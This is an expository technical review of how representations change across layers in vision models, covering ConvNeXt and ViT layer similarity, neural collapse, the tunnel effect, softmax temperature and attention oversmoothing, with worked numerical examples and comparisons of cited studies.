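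In the ViT and DINOv2, information imbalance grew smoothly with the distance between layers. In iGPT, the layers were so similar that the imbalance never rose above 0.15. In ConvNeXt, it changed erratically. For example, the imbalance relative to the middle layer was about 0.2 at layer 5, 0.3 at layer 6 and below 0.2 at the next layer. The standard deviation of such changes between adjacent layers was at least 0.1 in ConvNeXt and below 0.05 in the other models. Using more images did not smooth ConvNeXt's curve, so a small sample was not the cause.

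Mahaut and Baroni also trained a separate linear probe for each ImageNet class at each layer. In ConvNeXt, the probe accuracy for pizza reached 100% at an early layer, dropped to 50% for a few layers and then spiked repeatedly. They take this to mean that different layers specialize in different classes.

That interpretation needs some caution because the probes used ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images per class, and held out only a tenth of it for testing. With about five test images per class, swings of this size could easily be noise. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because ViT and iGPT had smoother curves on the same test. But ConvNeXt's curves were also much smoother when a single probe had to distinguish all the classes in a dataset. The evidence for irregular neighborhoods is therefore stronger than the evidence for specialized layers.

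A sudden change between two adjacent ConvNeXt layers on a damaged image would therefore be hard to interpret without the same measurement on clean images. Such a change would be more unusual in a ViT.

### What classifiers stop emphasizing in their last layers

Mahaut and Baroni next examined what makes images neighbors. They scored 2,000 images for edge density, color warmth and texture, and for each property grouped the 100 highest-scoring, 100 middle and 100 lowest-scoring images into three categories. They then counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbors shared at least one of these nine categories with it. Random neighbors would share one 15.2% of the time.

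The figure was above 48% in the early layers of all four models. It fell considerably in the late layers of the two classifiers, ViT and ConvNeXt, but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. A second test used human labels and 50 sample images. Agreement among the neighbors' labels increased with depth in every model except iGPT, where it was low throughout and peaked in the middle layers. So DINOv2's late layers grouped images by both meaning and low-level appearance.

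The paper's nearest-neighbor test shows that color, edges and texture no longer determine which images are closest in the late layers. The paper concludes that classifiers discard this low-level information, but the test can't establish that, because a direction with little variance hardly affects which images are closest. A linear probe might still recover color from these layers. Because noise and blur alter color, edges and texture, a detector that compares distances in a classifier's last layer may be less sensitive to noise and blur than one that uses an earlier layer.

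### Architecture, objective and readout

The low-level pattern faded in both classifiers, a CNN and a transformer, so the training objective is a more natural explanation than the architecture. But the evidence is incomplete. The two models that kept the pattern are both transformers, each with more than three times as many parameters as either classifier, and the comparison lacks a self-supervised CNN.

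In Mahaut and Baroni's study of smoothness, a ConvNeXt trained with the objective of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, had markedly smoother steps than ConvNeXt classifiers. So did ConvNeXt V2, which learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. Neither was as smooth as the transformers. The training objective therefore probably accounts for some of the ConvNeXt classifiers' roughness and the architecture for some of the rest, but the models also differed in training data and design details. Smaller ConvNeXt classifiers had even larger jumps, of up to 0.9, whereas DINOv3 transformers followed the same trend at every size.

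Other comparisons differ on how much each factor matters, partly because they include different models. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) found that architecture was the main predictor of similarity between models. Transformers clustered together even when their training objectives differed as much as those of DeiT, DINO and CLIP, and CNNs formed a separate, looser cluster. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compared only ViTs, so architecture could not explain its results. In the last layer, CLS tokens were usually most similar between models trained in similar ways. Patch tokens followed a different pattern. Those of CLIP and an ordinary classifier had little in common, although their CLS tokens were fairly similar.

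How a model reads out its answer also affects its late layers. Raghu and colleagues found that in the final block of a ViT that classifies from the CLS token, most patch tokens were still most similar to the image patch at their own location. ResNet activations were much less tied to location. Part of this difference seems to arise because a ResNet averages all positions before classifying. When the researchers trained a ViT to do the same, its tokens also lost much of their link to location. Probes on single tokens from late layers classified images well for the ResNet and the averaging ViT, but poorly for the ViT with a CLS token.

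Attributing a pattern to architecture requires comparing a CNN and a ViT with the same objective, data and readout, and preferably a similar size. None of these comparisons keeps all of those factors constant.

### How the pattern forms during training

Kapil and Upla (2026), in *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-II*, trained a ViT-Small/16 for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and measured its CLS tokens on the same 1,000 validation images throughout. The average CKA between layers fell quickly early in training and then settled, so the layers became less alike as the model learned. SVCCA, another similarity measure, which compares the main directions of variation, followed the same pattern. Adjacent layers were still highly similar at the end of training, and the least similar adjacent pair was layers 4 and 5.

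They also estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an image's activation can move while staying among those of other images. Their estimator, TwoNN, uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors:

μ = r₂ / r₁

If activations are spread evenly around each point in d dimensions, μ exceeds a value m with probability m⁻ᵈ. The second neighbor is more than 1.5 times as far away as the first in 44% of cases when d is 2, but in only 0.03% when d is 20. Ratios close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension.

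Intrinsic dimension rose in nearly all layers early in training and then leveled off. In the trained model, it increased with depth up to layer 8, stayed high through layer 10 and then dropped sharply, leaving layer 12 among the lowest. Class compression could produce such a drop, but it can't be the only cause in general, because *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* reports a similar expansion and contraction in transformers trained to reconstruct images, a task without class labels.

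An earlier paper on the same kind of model, *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026), found that effective rank, a count of the directions that share the variance, was larger in deeper layers. This is compatible with intrinsic dimension falling in the last layers, just as a coiled wire extends in three directions although a point on it can move along only one. The fall in intrinsic dimension is therefore not evidence that a participation ratio would also fall there.

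Kapil and Upla measured one small ViT on one dataset and did not test whether ViTs of other sizes or CNNs develop in the same way. Other models may well develop differently. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) compared ResNets with ViTs and found that the course of training depends on the architecture and the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights. A survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), summarizes the result as more synchronized changes across layers in ViTs and more gradual or less aligned changes in ResNets.

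### The U-shaped entropy profile

A different measure gives almost the reverse picture. Tian, Xu and Li (2025), in *Distillation Dynamics*, a paper published at the AAAI conference in 2026, reported that entropy in ViTs first falls with depth and then rises. They sorted the numbers in each token into 100 equal bins and computed

E = −Σ pₙ log₂ pₙ

where pₙ is the share of the token's numbers in bin n. Entropy is low when most of the numbers fall into a few bins. They then averaged it over tokens and images.

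In CaiT-S24, a 24-layer ViT variant, entropy on 32 ImageNet images fell until around layers 8 and 9, then rose. The researchers found the same U shape in a standard supervised ViT, where entropy was lowest near layer 9, and in a masked autoencoder, a ViT trained to reconstruct hidden patches, where it was lowest near layer 4. They interpret the fall as the model compressing the image and the rise as the model building features for the task.

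The average size of the activations also traced a U in CaiT-S24, which Tian and colleagues take as strong support. But the entropy measure depends on activation size, because its bins cover the full range of activations across all layers, and a layer with small activations can occupy only a few of them. If a layer's activations covered many bins, halving them all would lower its entropy by about one bit without removing any information about the image. The U in entropy may therefore largely reflect how activation size changes with depth.

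The rise in entropy is consistent with the fall in intrinsic dimension in late layers. Entropy describes how the numbers within one token are distributed, while intrinsic dimension describes how the activations of different images are arranged. If every image had the same activation, the entropy could still be high.

The U shape develops during training. Tian and colleagues tracked DeiT-Tiny, a small ViT, as it learned to imitate CaiT-S24's class scores. Early in training, entropy mostly increased with depth. A dip appeared in the middle layers by epoch 120, and the final model had a clear minimum around layers 4 and 5. But the dip was not necessary for good performance. When the researchers also trained the first layer to match CaiT's, the model never developed a clear dip, yet its accuracy was 77.00%, compared with 76.99% without the matching.

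They did not report an entropy profile for any CNN. For their comparison with ResNet101, they instead treated each activation's list of channels as a signal and computed its frequency spectrum. In the last stage, the ResNet's spectrum was concentrated at low frequencies, while the spectrum of Swin, a transformer with local attention, was nearly flat. This is weak evidence that the two networks encode images differently, because the order of the channels is arbitrary. Reordering the channels, along with the weights applied to them, would change the spectrum but not the predictions.

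## How late layers compress images into class clusters, and when this hurts

Intrinsic dimension fell sharply in the last layers of the small ViT that Kapil and Upla trained. One possible cause is neural collapse, in which a classifier gathers all the images of a class around a single point. This makes the training classes easier to tell apart, but it removes differences between images that another task may need. Some networks compress their activations this way over many layers and others barely do, depending largely on what they were trained on.

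### Neural collapse step by step

Training often continues after a classifier labels every training image correctly. Training minimizes a loss, which for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss falls from 0.105 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.010 at 0.99, and it can always fall further if the class scores move further apart. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) examined the last-layer activations of CNNs during this continued training.

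They split the variation among the activations of the training images into two parts:

Σ_T = Σ_W + Σ_B

Σ_W is the covariance of the images around the mean of their own class, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. Four changes take place as training continues:

1. Σ_W shrinks towards zero, so all training images of a class end up at nearly the same point.
2. The class means move to equal distances from the overall mean and to the widest equal angles from one another. With C classes, the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1), which is an angle of 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.
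3. The classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
4. The classifier's decision becomes equivalent to choosing the nearest class mean.

The arrangement in step 2 is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short, and it limits the rank of the layer. The class means add up to zero when measured from the overall mean, so C of them span at most C − 1 directions. Once the spread within classes is negligible, the activations vary only in those directions. A last layer with 512 numbers per image would then use only nine dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

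A common measure of the first step is the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them:

mean ‖h − μ_c‖² / mean ‖μ_c − μ‖²

where h is an image's activation, μ_c the mean of its class and μ the overall mean. In the four-image example used earlier, where the first number (±2) might track background brightness and the second (±1) gives the class, the ratio is 4. If training shrinks the first number to ±0.2 and stretches the second to ±2, the ratio drops to 0.01. The classes are now much easier to separate, and brightness hardly affects the activations.

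This is useful for a classifier that doesn't need brightness, but it leaves only a weak signal for a new task that does, and that signal disappears if the first number shrinks to zero. At ±0.2 the information is still complete, even though the clusters are tight. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) likewise argues that neural collapse need not coincide with a loss of information about the input.

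*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) gives an example of complete collapse, in which a network learns to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five, "animals" and "objects", and maps all the images in each group to a single point. A new classifier trained on these activations can't distinguish the five kinds within a group, so its accuracy on the original ten classes cannot exceed 20%, however much training data it has.

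### Collapse on training images and on new ones

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks from three CNN families on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Training lasted 300 or 350 epochs and used no data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and flips). Neural collapse appeared throughout. Accuracy on test images and resistance to adversarial changes improved over the same period, and Papyan and colleagues counted both as benefits of collapse.

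However, they measured the collapse itself on the training images. Hui and colleagues repeated the measurement on test images. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio fell towards zero on the training images but leveled off well above zero on the test images, and Hui and colleagues found the same gap with other CNNs and datasets. The gap is unsurprising if collapse strictly means that every new image lands on the point of its correct class. A network with that property would classify as well as is theoretically possible even if it had learned from only ten images.

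As Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test images clustered more tightly and the training images less tightly. A tight cluster of training images is therefore poor evidence that the network will cluster new images tightly.

They also tested the two-group example in practice. They trained a ResNet-18 to separate animals from objects, saved it at several points, and fine-tuned each saved copy to recognize eight individual classes. The more collapsed copies reached lower accuracy, but they had presumably also trained for longer, and long training on two groups could make a network harder to adapt for reasons other than collapse.

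Earlier findings on transfer to new classes seem to conflict. According to *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026), Galanti and colleagues (2022) found that neural collapse carries over to new classes and helps explain why pretrained models are useful for them, while Li and colleagues (2023) found that limiting the collapse during pretraining improves transfer. Both can be true if the direction of compression matters. In *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), clusters need to be tight only along the directions that separate the new classes. Variation along other directions doesn't hurt transfer to those classes, and a different task may need it.

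Researchers also disagree about how often ordinary training produces complete collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that it may not occur in standard training, and *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* says that direct inspection of deep networks' activations does not support it. For transformers, *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) shows theoretically that collapse is optimal, but training may not reach that optimum. The small ViT in *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) came close to collapse on handwritten digits, an easy dataset, but its ratio leveled off between 0.015 and 0.021 and did not reach the study's usual threshold of 0.01 within 800 epochs.

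### The tunnel

Papyan and colleagues studied the last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) asked how much of a network takes part in the compression. They trained VGGs, ResNets and fully connected networks (MLPs) on 32 × 32 pixel images and fitted a linear probe to every layer. They then split each network at the point where the probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy, calling the layers up to that point the extractor and the later layers the tunnel.

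| Network | Training data | First layer at 95% of final accuracy | First layer at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

VGG-19 had almost finished separating the CIFAR-10 classes just over a third of the way through its layers. ResNet-34 took longer, and the point where it did so was less definite. Raising the threshold from 95% to 98% moved that point by nine layers on CIFAR-10, so accuracy must have risen slowly over those layers.

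Inside VGG-19's tunnel, images of the same class drew together, the class centers moved apart, and numerical rank fell to about ten, the number of classes. In ResNet-34, the rank stayed higher and rose briefly at layer 29, the end of the second-to-last stage. Without skip connections, this peak disappeared and accuracy leveled off two layers earlier. Skip connections therefore seem to weaken the tunnel without preventing it.

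To test how compression affects unfamiliar classes, Masarczyk and colleagues trained new linear probes on ten CIFAR-100 classes that the CIFAR-10 networks had never learned. Probe accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell along with the rank. Because the probes were trained on the new classes, a rotation of the activations can't explain the drop. The new classes were less linearly separable in the later layers.

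Rank and accuracy could both fall with depth without one causing the other. Stronger evidence comes from changing the training task. In networks trained on fewer CIFAR-100 classes, the tunnel started earlier, and so did the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. We would expect this if a network keeps only as many directions as its training classes require.

Adding layers lengthened the tunnel but not the extractor. The tunnel always began at layer 4 in MLPs of different depths, and at layer 7 in both VGG-16 and VGG-19. Shorter VGGs trained from scratch were about as accurate as the full network if they had at least as many layers as its extractor.

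The tunnel also forms much earlier in training than neural collapse does. The rank of VGG-19's deeper layers fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 weight updates, long before the network could classify all its training images. Low rank can precede neural collapse because images of one class can still be widely spread along the few remaining directions, and this spread can shrink later. In a preliminary experiment on a small fully connected network, Hui and colleagues found that the spread within classes shrank first and most in the last hidden layer, then less in the layers before it.

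The tunnel contributes to accuracy, even though its weights changed little during training. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset those weights to their starting values, accuracy dropped considerably.

### A test on 64 networks

The evidence for the tunnel came from networks trained on small images with at most 100 classes, and none of them were transformers. Harun, Lee and colleagues tested how general the tunnel was in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024). They trained 64 networks from the VGG, ResNet and ViT families, 52 of them on ImageNet-100 and the others on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They then fitted 8,604 linear probes in total, using each network's own training task and eight other datasets, including ones of flowers, birds, aircraft and pets.

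Their main measure was the share of the best out-of-distribution accuracy that a network retained:

r = 100 × a_p / a_m

a_m is the highest probe accuracy any layer reaches on a new dataset, and a_p is the probe accuracy at the last layer before the classifier. If the best layer reaches 80% and the last reaches 60%, the network retains 75% of its best accuracy.

In 39 of the 64 networks, average retention across the eight datasets was below 80%, which the researchers classed as a strong tunnel. Another 13 had a medium tunnel and eight a weak one. The remaining four retained at least 95% and had practically no tunnel. Networks trained on CIFAR always had a tunnel.

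Harun and colleagues then compared networks in pairs to see what made the difference:

| Change | Retained before | Retained after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random crops and flips in training | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Skip pooling in the first two stages of a VGG, for 32 × 32 images | 64.9% | 84.4% |
| Deepen a VGG from 11 to 17 layers | 89.2% | 69.4% |
| Replace an 11-layer VGG with ResNet-34 | 87.2% | 62.8% |

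The number of classes affected the tunnel much more than the number of images did. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, going from 10 classes to 50 or 100 greatly weakened the tunnel. With 100 classes, going from 100 images per class to 700 had a relatively small effect. This fits the account of rank above, since a network needs more directions to separate more classes.

Higher resolution also helped, though the size of the gain depends on the measure. For retention, the gain over 32 × 32 images was negligible at 64 × 64 and small at 128 × 128 and 224 × 224. Retention compares a network's last layer only with its own best layer, so it misses improvements shared by all layers. Harun and colleagues therefore also subtracted chance from a network's accuracy on its training task and from its accuracy on the new data, then multiplied the results. On this measure, 128 × 128 and 224 × 224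 images had a large effect.

To rank the factors, they trained a regression model to predict retention from eight properties of each network and its training, and estimated how much each property contributed. The number of classes contributed most, followed by augmentation. Whether the network was a CNN or a ViT contributed least. The model explained only 62% of the variation in retention.

Excess capacity played a minor role in the regression, although the original study had treated it as the main source of the tunnel. The comparison with ResNet-34 in the table looks like stronger evidence against the original study's view, because ResNet-34 had more than twice as many parameters per training image as the VGG, but the two networks also differ in depth and design. Size may still matter on small datasets. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that larger networks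 often had features of lower rank, and that in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the effective rank of most layers, as the paper defines it, fell to near zero.

Harun and colleagues also probed eight publicly available models pretrained on ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. They found a weak tunnel in two ResNet-50s, one trained with labels and one without, and none in the ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B models. ViT-B cannot show the part of neural collapse in which class means form a simplex, because a simplex of 1,000 class means needs 999 dimensions and a ViT-B token has only 768. Limiting rank to the number of classes is a severe restriction when there are ten classes, but it does not restrict a 768-dimensional token when there are 1,000. Even so, the best layer in a pretrained transformer can come before the last. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*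 found that the best layer moves earlier as the new data differ more from the pretraining data.

The two studies also differ on what tunnel layers learn. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. When they joined the extractor from the first task to the tunnel from the second, accuracy on the first task was 92.5%, compared with 92.0% with the original tunnel. They concluded that the tunnel compresses in the same way regardless of the task. Harun and colleagues repeated the swap with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, and accuracy on the first set fell from 64.0% to 37.6% at low resolution and from 74.4% to 54.3% at high resolution. So on these harder tasks, the tunnel layers had learned something specific to their classes.

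### Where the tunnel starts

Masarczyk and colleagues located the start of the tunnel by accuracy on the training task, while Harun and colleagues placed it at the layer with the highest accuracy on new datasets. These points can be far apart. In a 17-layer VGG trained on 32 × 32 images, the probe for the training task reached 95% of its final accuracy at layer 14, but accuracy on the new datasets began to fall at layer 9. With 224 × 224 images, it began to fall at layer 13.

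Between layers 9 and 14, the low-resolution network kept improving at its own task while becoming less useful for other tasks, so surplus layers alone don't explain its compression. In VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the training classes were already easy to separate by layer 7. The two definitions nearly coincide there, which may be why the original study did not need to distinguish them.

The distinction matters when removing the tunnel. Sciandra and colleagues look for the boundary between the extractor and the tunnel during training. After each epoch, they compute the ratio of within-class to between-class variance in every layer, using 5% of the training images. They assign a layer to the extractor if its ratio has risen since the first epoch and to the tunnel if it has fallen. Once no layer has switched groups for 15 epochs, they replace the tunnel with a small classifier and continue training.

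The shortened MLPs, VGGs and ResNets were about as accurate as the full ones, and Sciandra and colleagues did not have to assume complete neural collapse. But equal accuracy on the training task tests only the first definition. Cutting Harun and colleagues' VGG at layer 14 would keep most of the training accuracy, but the shortened network would still include five layers in which accuracy on new classes was falling.

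### Softmax temperature and the scale of the class scores

Data and depth are not the only conditions that affect compression. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, produced it in networks that otherwise had little of it by changing one number in the softmax formula:

p_k = exp(e_k / T) / Σ_j exp(e_j / T)

Here e_k is the score for class k and T is the temperature. With scores of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 at T = 1, but 0.55 and 0.45 at T = 10. Training at a high temperature is equivalent to starting with very small class scores.

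At first such a network gives every class nearly the same probability, and it can lower the loss only by making its scores much larger. It does this fastest when successive layers line up and amplify the same direction. If ten layers each double the same direction, it grows about a thousandfold, while other directions grow much less. Numerical rank falls because it counts only directions that are large enough relative to the largest. The effect reinforces itself because the rank of a layer's weight update cannot exceed the rank of the activations that enter the layer.

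In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, low initial scores reduced the rank of the class scores from 947 to 128. The drop in out-of-distribution accuracy between the best layer and the last rose from 5% to 22%. For a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, the rank fell from 99 to 72 and the accuracy drop rose from 16% to 51%. The networks in such pairs reportedly reached comparable final accuracy on the training task. Because only the scale of the scores was changed, this is better evidence that compression harms transfer than a comparison of different architectures would be.

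The ranks are also lower than neural collapse predicts, since the simplex for 1,000 classes has rank 999. A network can classify with far fewer directions because softmax is nonlinear. For example, the class centers could lie on a circle, with each class scored by how far an activation extends in the direction of its center. Each center would then score highest for its own class, and multiplying all the scores by a large number would bring the probability of the correct class close to 1. Masarczyk and colleagues prove that two dimensions are enough for any number of classes, although trained networks stay far above that minimum.

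These results also suggest why VGGs have longer tunnels than ResNets. VGG-19 starts training with smaller class scores, and on CIFAR-100 it lost 58% of its best out-of-distribution accuracy by the last layer even with the temperature unchanged. Lowering the scores further made little difference to this loss. Part of the apparent difference between architectures may therefore come from the initial scale of the scores, which depends on layer width, the initial weights and the placement of normalization.

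Compression did, however, make the same networks better at detecting unfamiliar images. When a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 was shown random pairs of one CIFAR-100 image and one CIFAR-10 image, the probability that it picked out the unfamiliar CIFAR-10 image rose from 62% to 76%, where guessing would give 50%. The gain was much smaller for a ViT-B pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, from 92% to 94%.

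### Attempts to control the collapse

If compression helps detection and hurts transfer, a network might do better with different amounts of it in different layers. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) built such networks in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. They used the encoder, the main body of the network, to learn new classes, and added a two-layer projector after it to detect them.

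In the encoder they added a penalty on the distance between each image's activation and its nearest neighbor in the same batch:

L = −(1/N) Σ log (distance to the nearest neighbor)

The penalty grows without limit as two activations approach each other, so it discourages tight clusters. They also replaced batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics of the whole batch, with group normalization, which rescales each image's activations separately. In the projector, they instead encouraged collapse by fixing the weights of both layers to a simplex.

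The networks were trained on ImageNet-100 and tested on eight datasets of new classes. In the table, a lower collapse ratio means tighter clusters. Transfer error is the error of a probe trained on the new classes. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the network accepts as familiar when it is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Network and layer | Collapse ratio | Transfer error | Detection error |
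|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, ordinary | 0.77 | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ViT-Tiny, ordinary | 2.47 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| ViT-Tiny, encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

As expected, VGG17's encoder clusters images loosely and transfers best, while its projector clusters them tightly and is best at detecting unfamiliar images, although it still accepts about two-thirds of those as familiar. Across VGG17's layers, tighter clustering also went with better detection and worse transfer.

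The ViT fits this pattern less well. Its encoder had a collapse ratio more than twice that of the ordinary ViT-Tiny, yet transfer error hardly changed. Its projector was slightly less collapsed than the ordinary network by this ratio, but was better at detection and much worse at transfer. Something other than cluster tightness must have caused these differences, perhaps the fixed projector weights.

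Another test on VGG17 is also evidence against a simple rule that looser clusters transfer better. When Harun and colleagues applied their method but kept batch normalization instead of switching to group normalization, the encoder's collapse ratio was 1.40. Its clusters were looser than the ordinary VGG17's, but its transfer error was slightly worse, at 52.0% compared with 49.5%. Most or all of the full method's improvement in transfer therefore depended on the switch to group normalization. That switch did loosen the clusters, but it may also have helped by removing the network's reliance on batch statistics, which differ between the old data and the new.

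A network can do well on its own task without keeping every direction. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that networks with more total compression were more accurate on the task they were trained for. But the more accurate networks also had a higher effective dimension at the output. A network can therefore compress its representations across layers and still have a comparatively high-dimensional final layer, so a single number for "collapse" would not distinguish the two properties.

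### New classes and damaged images of old ones

Almost all the evidence that class compression hurts comes from new classes, meaning classes the network never learned. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan say explicitly that they study new classes, and they contrast this with studies of noise and corruption. The probes in the tunnel experiments also had to separate new classes.

To classify a corrupted photograph of a dog, the classifier needs only the directions that separate dogs from its other training classes, and neural collapse preserves those directions. Shrinking the other directions could even help if most of the noise lies along them. Papyan and colleagues expected collapse to make a classifier more stable against random noise because it places the class centers as far apart as possible.

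In the 2023 tunnel study, Masarczyk and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on several other datasets, and accuracy fell least in the tunnel on STL-10. Nine of STL-10's ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10, but its photographs come from ImageNet. Changing the source of the images thus reduced accuracy in the late layers less than changing the classes did. STL-10 photographs are clean, though, so this doesn't establish how the same layers respond to noise or blur.

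Compression can also hurt when an image is corrupted. Hui and colleagues found that even clean test images do not land exactly on the class centers. A corrupted image may enter the late layers closer to the wrong class, and layers that draw activations towards class centers could then move it closer still, until it resembles an ordinary member of that class.

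## How image patches become alike in deep vision transformers

Oversmoothing happens within a single image, unlike neural collapse. Its patch tokens can become so alike that a patch of sky has nearly the same vector as a patch of the bird in front of it. Early theory suggested that attention makes this almost unavoidable. Measurements on trained models are more mixed, and in some of them accuracy is higher when tokens are more similar.

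### Attention as averaging

Attention gives each token a weighted average of all the tokens' contents, with positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose an image has two patches, and their tokens are the single numbers 3 and 1. Each token puts a weight of 0.75 on itself and 0.25 on the other:

0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5

0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5

The mean is still 2, but the difference has dropped from 2 to 1. Each further layer with the same weights halves the difference again, so after twelve layers 1/4096 of the original difference is left.

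A skip connection adds the old tokens back, which gives 5.5 and 2.5. The difference grows from 2 to 3, but the mean doubles from 2 to 4, so the difference relative to the mean falls to 75% of its original value. After twelve layers it falls to about 3%. The skip connection slows the smoothing considerably but doesn't stop it.

*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves a general version of the result for attention without skip connections. Multiplying attention matrices gives another matrix with positive entries and rows that add up to 1, so several rounds of attention amount to one round of averaging. The paper calls this a low-pass filter because it keeps what the tokens share and weakens their differences.

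The example leaves out several parts of a real ViT. Value matrices transform the tokens before attention averages them, and can reverse their sign. The feedforward network can push similar tokens apart. Layer normalization rescales the tokens. Each layer also computes its attention weights from the tokens instead of using fixed weights, which makes the tokens converge faster in a network made only of attention.

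### The theorem on pure attention

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied transformers without skip connections or feedforward networks. They measured how far the tokens are from being identical by

res(X) = X − 1xᵀ

where X has one row per token, x is the single vector that best fits all the rows, and 1xᵀ repeats x in every row. With one attention head per layer, each layer satisfies

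‖res(X_new)‖ ≤ c ‖res(X)‖³, with c = 4β/√d

where β is a bound on the size of the weights and d is the length of the vectors that the head compares to compute attention. Over L layers, this becomes

‖res(X_L)‖ ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖res(X₀)‖^(3^L)

The convergence is "doubly exponential" because the exponent 3^L grows exponentially with depth. If c is 1 and the residual starts at 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. If the residual instead halved at each layer, as in the two-token example without skip connections, it would take 26 layers to become that small.

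The cube comes from how attention computes each token's weights, which depend on how that token compares with the others. Softmax cancels any shift that applies equally to all of a token's scores, so the weights of two tokens can differ only through a term that contains the residual twice. When the residual is small, all tokens use nearly the same weights and receive nearly the same average. The remaining differences are that term multiplied by the residual once more.

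The bound guarantees convergence only when the weights and the initial residual are small enough. If c is 1 and the residual is 2, the bound allows the residual to grow to 8. Dong and colleagues report that tokens converged in a much wider range of cases than the bound covers.

Skip connections change the result because they let information bypass any layer, which makes the output a sum over many paths. In a twelve-block model with one head per block, one path passes through all twelve attention operations, twelve paths pass through only one, and one path bypasses all twelve. Without skip connections, only the path through all twelve exists. Dong and colleagues proved that with skip connections there are infinitely many settings of the weights for which the residual never shrinks, however deep the network. The simplest sets all value weights to zero, so that attention adds nothing. The proof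 shows that a transformer can avoid collapse, but not that training will produce weights that avoid it.

Feedforward networks loosen the bound by multiplying c by the largest factor by which they can stretch the distance between two inputs. More stretching slows the convergence, but Dong and colleagues point out that it also makes the model more sensitive to small changes in its input, so protecting against oversmoothing could reduce robustness. They concluded that layer normalization does not help, because rescaling cannot increase rank. In *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, Zhang and Papyan (2026) report that later theory contradicts this conclusion, citing a 2024 analysis in which layer normalization lets tokens settle at a higher rank.

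Dong and colleagues also removed the skip connections from three trained language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, and the tokens quickly converged. But this gave the feedforward networks inputs unlike those they were trained on, and the researchers expected retraining to slow the convergence. They did not test vision models.

### Why trained transformers need not oversmooth

Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, found that researchers had used the word for three different outcomes:

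- Input convergence: all tokens become the same vector.
- Angle convergence: all tokens point in the same direction, as (1, 2) and (2, 4) do.
- Rank collapse: all tokens lie on one line through zero, as (1, 2) and (−1, −2) do.

Tokens that meet one definition also meet those below it, but not the reverse. The last pair has rank one, yet its tokens point in opposite directions. For rank, Dovonon and colleagues used effective rank:

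exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

where pₖ is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them. Like the participation ratio, it ranges from 1 for a single direction to n for n equally strong ones.

Their argument concerns a simplified layer with a skip connection:

X_new = X + A X H

A holds the attention weights, and H combines the value weights with the weights that project attention's output back into the residual stream. The layer multiplies each component of the tokens by 1 + λ_A λ_H, where λ_A and λ_H are eigenvalues of A and H. The component that all tokens share has λ_A = 1, and the other components have smaller λ_A.

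In the two-token example, λ_A is 1 for the mean and 0.5 for the difference. If H is 1, the layer multiplies the mean by 2 and the difference by 1.5, as before. If H is −0.5, it multiplies the mean by 0.5 and the difference by 0.75, so the difference relative to the mean grows by half at every layer. In general, the tokens converge if the eigenvalues of H are all positive. If the eigenvalues all lie between −1 and 0, the differences grow relative to the mean. The rank can still fall to one, because a single pattern of differences may come to dominate.

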